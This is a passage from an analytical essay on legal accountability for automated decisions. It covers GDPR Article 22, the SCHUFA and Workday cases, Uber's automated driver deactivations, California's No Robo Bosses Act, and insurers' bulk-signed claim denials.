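Justice Kerr, dissenting, accepted that most decisions involve a mental process but thought this might soon be "an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static," he wrote. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano passed that test, unlike a dog catcher who sends out a tax demand, because he had the authority, Pintarich's request was on his desk, and he meant to send a letter about it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter,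 gets it back with a mistake in it and signs without checking, and who would not be allowed to disown it. He also found it artificial for the tax office to treat the letter as a decision about the payment date but not about the interest.

Courts have seldom come closer to endorsing the theorists' claim than in this case, where the majority distinguished an output from a decision, as Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond do with their word "calcucision". The distinction let the tax office escape a promise made in its own name because its officer had not read what its system had generated. On this reasoning, an agency that gives its outputs less thought can be held to fewer decisions. The reasoning could also prevent someone from challenging an unlawful automated bill, if the law allows a challenge only to a "decision" and no official made one. The majority did not rule on that question and accepted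 that their test might not suit every issue.

The ruling supports the claim about choice better than the claim about accountability. The tax office had to defend itself before two sets of judges, and in 2016 it waived part of the interest, partly because the misleading figure had led Pintarich to borrow. On appeal, his lawyers also tried to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on, but the court refused to hear these arguments because they came too late. Legislators can also provide that a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own, as in an Australian law on business names that Kerr cited. Under such a law, nobody has to show that a person reached the decision.

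### Article 22 of the GDPR

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this right to 1978, when France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. An EU directive made it a general right in 1995, and it has been part of the GDPR since 2018.

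The article applies only if three conditions hold. First, there must be a decision, a term the regulation never defines. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's finances, health or performance at work. Third, the decision must affect the person seriously enough. Cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit does so by changing the person's legal position. The regulation's own examples of decisions it covers are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

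Most of the practical argument is about the word "solely". If any human involvement took a decision outside the article, an employer could avoid the article by having a clerk click "confirm" on every rejection. European regulators ruled this out in 2017 guidelines, which Rijo quotes, by requiring that the involvement be meaningful and "not a token review".

An organisation may still automate such a decision in any of three situations:

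- the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must also tell people that it is using automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

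### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them, saying that these were trade secrets and that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

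In a real case, OQ got much the same answers as Heilbrunn's hypothetical rejected job applicant. The lender could not have explained the score, because lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates it. SCHUFA could have explained it but said it had made no decision. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ took the commissioner to court.

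The German judges referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled for her on the main point in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court considered the three conditions in turn. "Decision" was broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the German judges, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was inadequate.

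A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, found it much less obvious that a score is a decision, and noted that the Court relied heavily on the German judges' description of what banks do. This is a fair criticism of how the Court read the word "decision", because in ordinary language the bank makes the decision, using SCHUFA's prediction. SCHUFA wanted the Court to treat its scores as merely preparatory material, which Boos excludes from her definition.

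The Court's better argument was that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank, which did owe her one, would have nothing to tell her. The judges assigned SCHUFA the role of decision-maker, and so made it answerable, because it had the information and its output settled the matter. They did not claim that anyone at SCHUFA had weighed up OQ's application.

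This makes the credit agency accountable too, because the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on it "rather than just on the lender", as the privacy lawyer Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The prohibition applies whether or not OQ invokes it, so SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covers it. The German judges considered only one possible basis for an exception, a German statute on scoring, and they seriously doubted that it was sufficient because it regulated the use of scores, not their production.

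This has two awkward consequences. First, whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on how its customers behave, so the same score could be a decision when it goes to a bank that follows it and only information when it goes to a bank that weighs it against other evidence. Second, the remedy is incomplete, because a person at SCHUFA can correct a score but only the bank can grant the loan. OQ therefore gained someone who had to explain the result and could be made to change part of it, but not someone with authority over the whole refusal.

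### The explanation owed to the person

The CJEU had not decided how much a scorer has to reveal, and the question came before it in a dispute over a mobile telephone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked for an explanation, she received information suggesting that her credit was very good, although the calculation behind the refusal had produced the opposite result.

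The Court held in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (press release *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company had to describe, in plain language, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a complete account of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Kleinberg and his co-authors recommend much the same experiment to an investigator who suspects discrimination.

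That kind of explanation helps people even when nobody exercised judgment. Suppose CK learns that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one (an invented example). She can check whether the company has the right date, and she can argue that a recent move is weak evidence of whether she will pay €10 a month. She will not learn why anyone thought the length of her stay should matter unless the company also explains its design-level choices.

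A company can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. If it believes an explanation would expose one, it must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. Austrian law had generally excluded access in such cases, but the CJEU ruled out a blanket exclusion. A regulator or court can therefore examine the company's record even when the customer cannot, which partly answers the complaint that audit trails are useless to outsiders.

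The process was slow, however, and few people would pursue a dispute over a telephone contract for so long. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the credit agency had not explained itself properly, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the agency had told her enough. In May 2025, Rijo reports, an Austrian court applied the CJEU's guidance and gave the agency four weeks to supply the information.

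### Hiring software and the employers that use it

In the United States, the equivalent dispute is about discrimination. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications, including tools that screen and recommend candidates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used it and, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025), received no offers. He sued Workday rather than the employers in a federal court in California, alleging that its tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability.

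Workday replied that it was not Mobley's employer or prospective employer, and federal employment law is mostly about what employers do. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent, meaning someone who performs a task on another's behalf. She thought it plausible that the customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the software's degree of automation and authority were central to her ruling. The three federal statutes Mobley relied on include an employer's agents in their definition of "employer", so Workday could be directly liable, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains.

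The judge rejected a different theory, that Workday was an employment agency. She also dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination at this first stage but kept the claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disproportionately shut out a protected group, whatever anyone intended. Unlike intentional discrimination or the test in Pintarich, disparate impact does not depend on anyone's state of mind. It requires only a practice, an effect and a party responsible for the practice. People who have lost a job or a loan because of software will usually do better under rules that do not require proof of a mental state.

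On 16 May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) puts the potential membership in the millions. An applicant rejected by 100 employers would ordinarily have to bring 100 small cases, each involving a different recruiter and a different explanation. If the same software screened all the applications, the problem of many hands is easier in one respect, because there is a single defendant who might be able to account for the pattern.

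Workday has kept trying to narrow the case. In January 2026 it argued that the federal law on age discrimination protects employees, but not job applicants, against disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had taken the same view, HR Dive reported. That month Judge Lin also said the evidence suggested that lawyers for the plaintiffs, who now number four, had been "asleep at the wheel". On 6 March she granted part of Workday's motion to dismiss claims and refused the rest. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, says the ruling had little effect.

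Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists three more rulings from the summer. The judge let the claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. But on 1 June a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the company did not have to hand them over.

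That ruling lets companies withhold the kind of record that Kleinberg and his co-authors wanted the law to make available. A company that tests its software for bias under its lawyers' direction can keep what it learns to itself, even though it may know more about the software's effects than anyone who sues it. In the Austrian case, a regulator or judge could at least have examined the secret information and weighed the interests on both sides. Mobley and the others will need to build their case from other records.

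By July 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether Workday was its customers' agent. The 2024 ruling establishes only that the law allows Mobley to hold Workday accountable if his allegations are true. It is still a serious obstacle to the claim that automation leaves nobody accountable. Judge Lin identified both a choice and who made it, since on the agency theory each employer chose to hand its screening over to Workday. That choice was about how to design the hiring process, and she did not need to find anyone who had read Mobley's applications.

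### New rules in Britain and the EU

Courts have been extending responsibility to scorers and vendors, but some legislators have been making it easier to automate. Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22, an organisation could let a computer make a significant decision only if one of the three exceptions applied. Now it generally can, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The general restriction now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data. The new articles also put into statute the idea that a decision is solely automated when no person is meaningfully involved.

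An organisation in Britain is still answerable for what its software does, but it no longer has to justify automating beforehand, and more depends on people objecting afterwards. Robodebt gives some reason to worry about this, because most people in its pilot never contacted the department. A right to human intervention that begins with a complaint does not help people who do not complain, who may well be those who least understand what has happened to them.

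In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a move in the same direction as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed, replacing the right not to be subject to them. Companies could also have relied on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The law firm Steptoe, in *The European Commission Published Its Proposed Reform of the EU Data Protection*, judged that the package would "significantly alter" the EU's approach to automated decisions.

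Member states seem to have resisted the change to Article 22. The first compromise draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate, apparently left it out, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports what the Council wants on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so the point may still be open. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

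Until then Article 22 applies as the CJEU has interpreted it. Uber was fined €825 million under the same article over the removal of drivers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has chosen recruitment as the subject of its 2027 enforcement action. A European applicant in Mobley's position could complain under Article 22 without proving discrimination if software had rejected her without meaningful human review and none of the three exceptions applied.

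## Uber, where software removed drivers

The €825 million fine concerned how Uber shut drivers in Europe out of its app between 2018 and 2022. Uber calls this deactivation. A deactivated driver gets no passengers, and so no income, through Uber until the company lifts the block.

### Fraud flags and low ratings

Uber's software tracked how people drove and how passengers rated them. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, drivers could be flagged for fraud if, for example, they took a detour that seemed meant only to raise the fare or accepted trips they had no intention of completing. A flag automatically deactivated the driver's account temporarily. A low customer rating did the same, and the deactivation became permanent if the rating stayed low.

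A hypothetical Uber driver, Karim, stops at a pharmacy because his passenger asks him to. The software flags the trip because it is four kilometres longer than the expected route, and by evening Karim cannot log in, though nobody at Uber has considered whether he cheated anyone.

The Dutch data protection authority announced on 21 August 2026 that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 over this system. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two breaches of the GDPR. Uber had made fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits, and it had not told drivers enough about them. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case with the Dutch authority, attributes the first breach to the "complete absence of human intervention" in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over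 automated driver suspensions* that a driver without an account cannot work, so even a temporary block was serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The CNIL dates the complaint to 2020, but *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) dates it to 2019. That press release came from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data.

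A GDPR fine can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that Uber's fine is about 1.85 per cent of its 2025 turnover. He also notes that the regulator has not published the number of drivers affected.

Uber has appealed. *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company called the fine disproportionate and said the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Uber told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It denies the finding on low ratings, saying it has never automated a permanent deactivation.

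Uber also argues that few people were affected, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year of the period and leaves out every suspension for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by it, which gives about €6.5 million a driver, overstates the fine per affected driver. The small number also weakens Uber's position, because a single employee could have reviewed 126 cases a year, or about one every three days. If people did make these decisions, as Uber says, the company should have little trouble producing the records.

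The temporary blocks are easier to defend. A bank freezes a card that may have been stolen and asks the customer afterwards, and a company that suspects fraud against its passengers might reasonably block a driver first and ask afterwards too. But the comparison holds only if someone asks the driver soon, because a driver who pays rent from this week's fares cannot wait as long as a shopper with a second card.

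The claim that automation ends choice is correct about each individual temporary block. Uber defended the blocks as brief, but did not say that anyone had decided on them. However, people at Uber had decided what rating was too low, what made a detour suspicious, and that drivers would be blocked before any inquiry. Uber could also stop the practice, and did. The fine was imposed on two companies, Uber B.V. and Uber Technologies Inc., and the people who set those thresholds are not named.

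### The reviewers in Kraków

Three years earlier, Uber had told a court about people who did review its software's output. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments on how Uber and a rival, Ola, used drivers' data. One judgment concerned four drivers, from Britain and Portugal, whom Uber had permanently removed for alleged fraud. In its messages to three of them, Uber did not say what they were alleged to have done.

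BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, sets out Uber's explanation. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team in Kraków, Poland, then took the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts and circumstances too, to confirm the fraud or rule it out. A lower court had accepted this explanation. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court relied on Uber's explanation that the two employees had to agree before deactivating anyone, and called that "meaningful human intervention".

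The appeal judges asked for evidence that the review had made a difference, and Uber provided little. It did not explain how the employees had influenced the outcome, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, which brought the case, quotes the court's complaint that Uber had not clarified the reviewers' qualifications or level of knowledge. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. Uber's own privacy statement did not help its case, because it told users that the company made automated decisions when it deactivated people for fraud (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*).

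The court concluded that the human involvement was not shown to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Eurofound (2023), an EU agency, slightly overstates this by reporting a finding that the reviews were only symbolic. The judges held that Uber had failed to prove that employees in Kraków looked at cases before approving removals, which is different from finding that they did not look. In a statement reproduced in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, Uber maintained that "these decisions were based on human review". That could be true and Uber could still have deserved to lose, because a judge cannot distinguish a company that reviews cases carefully but keeps no evidence of it from one that does not review them.

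The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him in person before removing him, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough. An interview also gives a driver the chance to offer an innocent explanation. In Karim's case, two employees could study the route for an hour and agree that he went four kilometres out of his way, but they would have to ask him or the passenger to learn about the pharmacy.

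The judgment and the fine cover different parts of Uber's system. The court dealt with permanent removals for fraud, where Uber could cite a risk team. The Dutch regulator dealt with temporary blocks for suspected fraud and with temporary and permanent deactivation for low ratings, where it found nobody involved. Uber answered the fine by saying that people reviewed permanent removals for fraud, but the regulator had not condemned those removals. Uber and the regulator contradict each other on the facts only about permanent removal for low ratings.

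### Proving that someone reviewed the case

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on human oversight, identifies two weaknesses in Article 22. The provision does not make clear how much human involvement is enough, and it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove whether a person made a decision. The Amsterdam court addressed the problem of proof by expecting Uber, which had the records and employed the reviewers, to provide it.

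On the first, the judges did not write a checklist, but their reasons and the European guidelines on Article 22 imply four conditions:

1. The reviewer must be someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the judgments, takes this from the guidelines. The company should be able to say who its reviewers are and what they know.
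2. The reviewer needs information beyond the data that raised the flag, and where the accusation is serious this should include the person's own account.
3. The reviewer must be free in practice to reject the output. A protocol that permits disagreement is weak evidence of this if nobody can point to a case in which a reviewer disagreed.
4. The company must keep a record of what reviewers did, with examples and numbers, because it will have to convince a court years later.

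The third condition is the hardest to check. If a risk team considers 1,000 flagged drivers and confirms every flag, the software may be extremely accurate, or the team may never question it. Someone would have to reopen a sample of the cases with fresh evidence to find out. Frequent disagreement is clearer evidence that reviewers have real power, though it also suggests that the software makes many mistakes. Notes of interviews with drivers would be more useful to a judge than the rate at which the team agreed or disagreed with the software.

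Meeting these conditions can leave a driver with less information. The court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision covers only decisions made solely by automated means. It ordered Uber to tell the three successful drivers which factors had counted and, in aggregate, how heavily, and held that Uber could not refuse outright by citing trade secrets. It made no such order for the man Uber had interviewed. Metikoš objects that software may play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for such an explanation although the decision was not fully automated. His objection is convincing, because Karim would want to know why the software flagged him whether or not somebody in Kraków later agreed with it, and knowing would help him prepare for an interview.

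### How long it took to make Uber answer

According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, from the drivers' union ADCU, an Amsterdam court found in October 2023 that Uber had still not properly explained the removal of two of the drivers, despite an earlier court order to do so. The court ordered Uber to pay them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

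The 171 French drivers have waited longer. Some of the conduct dates from 2018, eight years before the fine. The fine does not compensate them, but PersonalData.IO says it is preparing a class action to seek compensation. Uber is still disputing the Dutch regulator's two previous fines, of €10 million and €290 million, which arose from the same drivers' complaint. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn fines of this size on appeal.

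Uber was still accountable, in Bovens's sense, to both a regulator and a court. The problem of many hands hardly arose, because the GDPR places its duties on the company that controls the data. Unlike the Robodebt inquiry, however, the Uber fine did not name individuals.

The drivers got this far because they had the support of a union, a human rights organisation and data specialists. A driver acting alone would not have had that support, and would also have struggled to discover the breach of Article 22. Uber had not properly told drivers that software was making these decisions, which was a second breach.

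In a collective claim summarised on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software allocates rides and sets the driver's pay for each one. The 2023 judgments had already treated prices and ride allocation as automated decisions. Although an employee can interview a driver before removing him permanently, employees cannot consider every fare while passengers wait. If the foundation is right that none of the legal exceptions applies, Uber would have to change how it runs its business rather than just add reviewers.

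### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California has tried to write a standard of review into employment law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which draws on analyses by several law firms, employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The act defines such systems broadly, to include software that uses statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation, even if it is not sold as AI.

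If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a human reviewer must first corroborate the output with other information. The law firms list managers' evaluations, personnel records, the person's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses as supporting information. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the reviewer must reject it and the employer may not use it. Afterwards, the worker receives a written notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result, and can then ask for a description of the data.

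On paper, this is more specific than Article 22 about the reviewer's information and what must happen when the evidence does not support the output. Much will depend on the word "primarily", because an employer that describes a score as one consideration among several may argue that the duty to corroborate never arose. A worker who cannot see how the employer made the decision will find that hard to dispute.

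The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, SB 947, and its president, Lorena Gonzalez, summed up the principle as "That bosses should have souls." Danielle Ochs, a lawyer at Ogletree Deakins, which represents employers, agreed that the new rules "have teeth" but thought it unrealistic to expect a company to meet a long list of requirements for every tool it uses. Newsom had raised a similar objection in October 2025, when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, because its notification rules would have covered "even the most innocuous tools". SB 947 therefore dropped the requirement to tell workers in advance which systems their employer uses, so they will learn about the software only after it has counted against them.

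SmarterArticles raises a more basic objection, that the reviewer may end up checking the machine's work against "the machine's own numbers". For example, a warehouse worker's scanner might have a failing battery, leading the software to record long idle periods and recommend her dismissal. The reviewer could then find two earlier warnings in her file, both based on the same scanner, and an evaluation in which her manager calls her slow because of what the dashboard shows. All three documents would support the software's recommendation, but only because of the same faulty battery.

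A similar arrangement existed long before the Act. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour board that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the process. It dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in a little over a year at its Baltimore warehouse, which employed some 2,500. Unless we know how often supervisors overrode the system, we can conclude little about those 300 dismissals from their power to do so. The Amsterdam judges had the same difficulty with Uber's risk team.

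The Act may still work despite this objection. "Corroborate" ordinarily means to support something with other evidence, and the Labor Commissioner could require some of that evidence to come from outside the system under review. Talking to Dana or her colleagues would probably be enough to find out about the battery. But if a personnel file built from the software's warnings counts as corroboration, an employer could comply fully and still dismiss her by mistake. Her reviewer would then be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, having signed a decision already determined by the scanner data.

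The penalties are small, at most $500 per violation. If Amazon had dismissed all 300 Baltimore workers in breach of such a law, and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would have owed at most $150,000. Workers cannot sue under the Act, so if Dana suspects that nobody really looked into her case, she has to persuade the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to take it up.

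## US health insurers, whose doctors signed denials in bulk

Uber could not show the Amsterdam court that its reviewers had influenced the outcome for three of the four drivers. At the American health insurer Cigna, a licensed doctor signed the medical denials, and the company counted how many each doctor signed. These records seemed to show human review more clearly than Uber's evidence had, but the counts later became the main evidence that the doctors had barely looked at the claims.

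### How PxDx worked

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which the test confirmed. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay on the grounds that the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried the signature of one of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims.

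ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated such letters with The Capitol Forum in 2023, using internal records and interviews with former staff. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna handled some of these reviews through a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis:

1. Cigna listed certain tests and treatments and, for each one, the diagnoses for which it would pay.
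2. After the treatment, software compared the procedure and diagnosis codes on the bill with the list.
3. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically.
4. If they did not, the software sent the claim to a medical director for denial.
5. The medical director signed a batch of denials electronically, without opening the patients' files.

One former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the same claims would have taken about 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 75 doctors for those two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would take roughly one working week at the average speed.

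PxDx saved money partly by making it worthwhile to deny claims for cheap tests. A conventional denial, in which a nurse and a doctor read the file, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap test. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would let the company refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Cigna added it, although the officials acknowledged in their presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience".

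The officials who made that design choice knew roughly how many people it would affect. But nobody at Cigna had been judging these claims before 2014, so PxDx did not replace a doctor's careful judgment.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna replied that the reporting had distorted a simple process for paying doctors faster. PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and 94 per cent of the claims it checked were paid automatically. The check came after treatment, so nobody was refused care. A doctor who used the wrong code could correct it and resubmit the bill, and patients who stayed within Cigna's network should not have had to pay. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6 per cent, PxDx handled about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million automatically.

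The company also maintained that PxDx involved no algorithms, only software that "matches up codes". Matching codes by a fixed rule is an algorithm, though not a trained model. Cigna's comparison with Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, is more persuasive. Medicare also refuses bills with the wrong diagnosis code, and Cigna pointed out that it doesn't offer the physician a discussion with a doctor when it does so. If PxDx is that kind of clerical check, a second or so may be enough. However, ProPublica notes that Medicare's automatic system does not reject payment on medical grounds. Cigna's letter to van Terheyden rejected payment on those grounds, and state rules expect a doctor to use medical judgment for that kind of refusal.

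In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

### What the signature meant

The doctors formally had a choice, because they had the authority to refuse to sign, but former employees said they lacked both the information and the time for a meaningful review. The Australian judges in *Pintarich*, who looked for a mental process behind every decision, would have struggled to find one behind each of 300,000 denials signed in 100 hours. A doctor who signed a batch is better described as making one decision, to rely on the list. Someone who had studied the list and agreed with it could defend that decision,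 but van Terheyden's letter implied that a doctor had considered his test.

The medical directors were also at some risk of being blamed for a process that other people had designed, because their names were on the denial letters. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A former official who helped conceive PxDx said that Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

A longer review would not necessarily have helped van Terheyden. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter had already referred to his records, so until then van Terheyden had lacked a reviewer who did not work for the insurer.

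For its own purposes, Cigna recorded how quickly its medical directors cleared PxDx cases and sent them a scorecard every month. Van Terheyden had known nothing about PxDx when he received his bill, and a regulator who saw only the denial letters would have had little reason to doubt that a doctor had reviewed each claim. The speed records did much to make accountability possible, but only after reporters obtained them.

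Patients then sued Cigna in a federal court in California. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their main claim for benefits because, by Cigna's account, they could not point to anything in their plans that required payment or prohibited a system like PxDx. He let two other claims continue. One alleges that Cigna breached its duty to run the plans in members' interests. The other relies on California's unfair competition law and on a state statute that the patients argue requires licensed physicians, rather than computers, to decide what is medically necessary.

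By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had set the trial for November 2027, more than four and a half years after ProPublica's article.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing-home stay

The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns a forecast of how long patients will need care, which the company says doctors do not use to deny coverage. UnitedHealth is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run Medicare benefits with public money. Patients leaving hospital often need nursing and therapy in a nursing home, for which traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days. In 2020 UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, a company that manages this care for insurers. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation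 and physical abilities with those of 6 million earlier patients.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, describe the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The forecast for her was 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, a naviHealth client unconnected with UnitedHealth, stopped paying, although she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and found it owed her thousands of dollars.

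Internal documents showed that naviHealth wanted its case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the forecast in 2022, and within less than 1 per cent in 2023. The target applied to the combined stays of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with a combined forecast of 100 days could stay just under 101 days in total. One patient could stay an extra week only if others left early enough to make up for it. Even if the forecasts were right on average, a case manager would exceed the limit by chance almost half the time.

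Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing its targets, including this one, and for late paperwork. Another former employee described the job as "basically not using your clinical judgment". According to a training document, if a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave, case managers were to cite the forecast's comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

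The estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth over these practices. Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth stopped paying after two and a half weeks of physical therapy, and that his family then spent $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. They allege that nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment and that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from it. A separate group has sued Humana, another large insurer, over its use of the same software (*Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2023).

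UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not give employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. A spokesperson said the 1 per cent target was one measure among several, and that managers did not apply it to individual patients. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If they are unsure whether care is necessary, it says, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who decides under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. It says the coordinators do use the forecast to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay.

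Both accounts could be largely true. If the forecast determines when a coordinator reviews a case, and every extension counts against the coordinator's target, more cases will reach a physician around the predicted date. The physician may then refuse further payment without seeing the forecast. In that case, the software would have influenced the decision even though a doctor made it.

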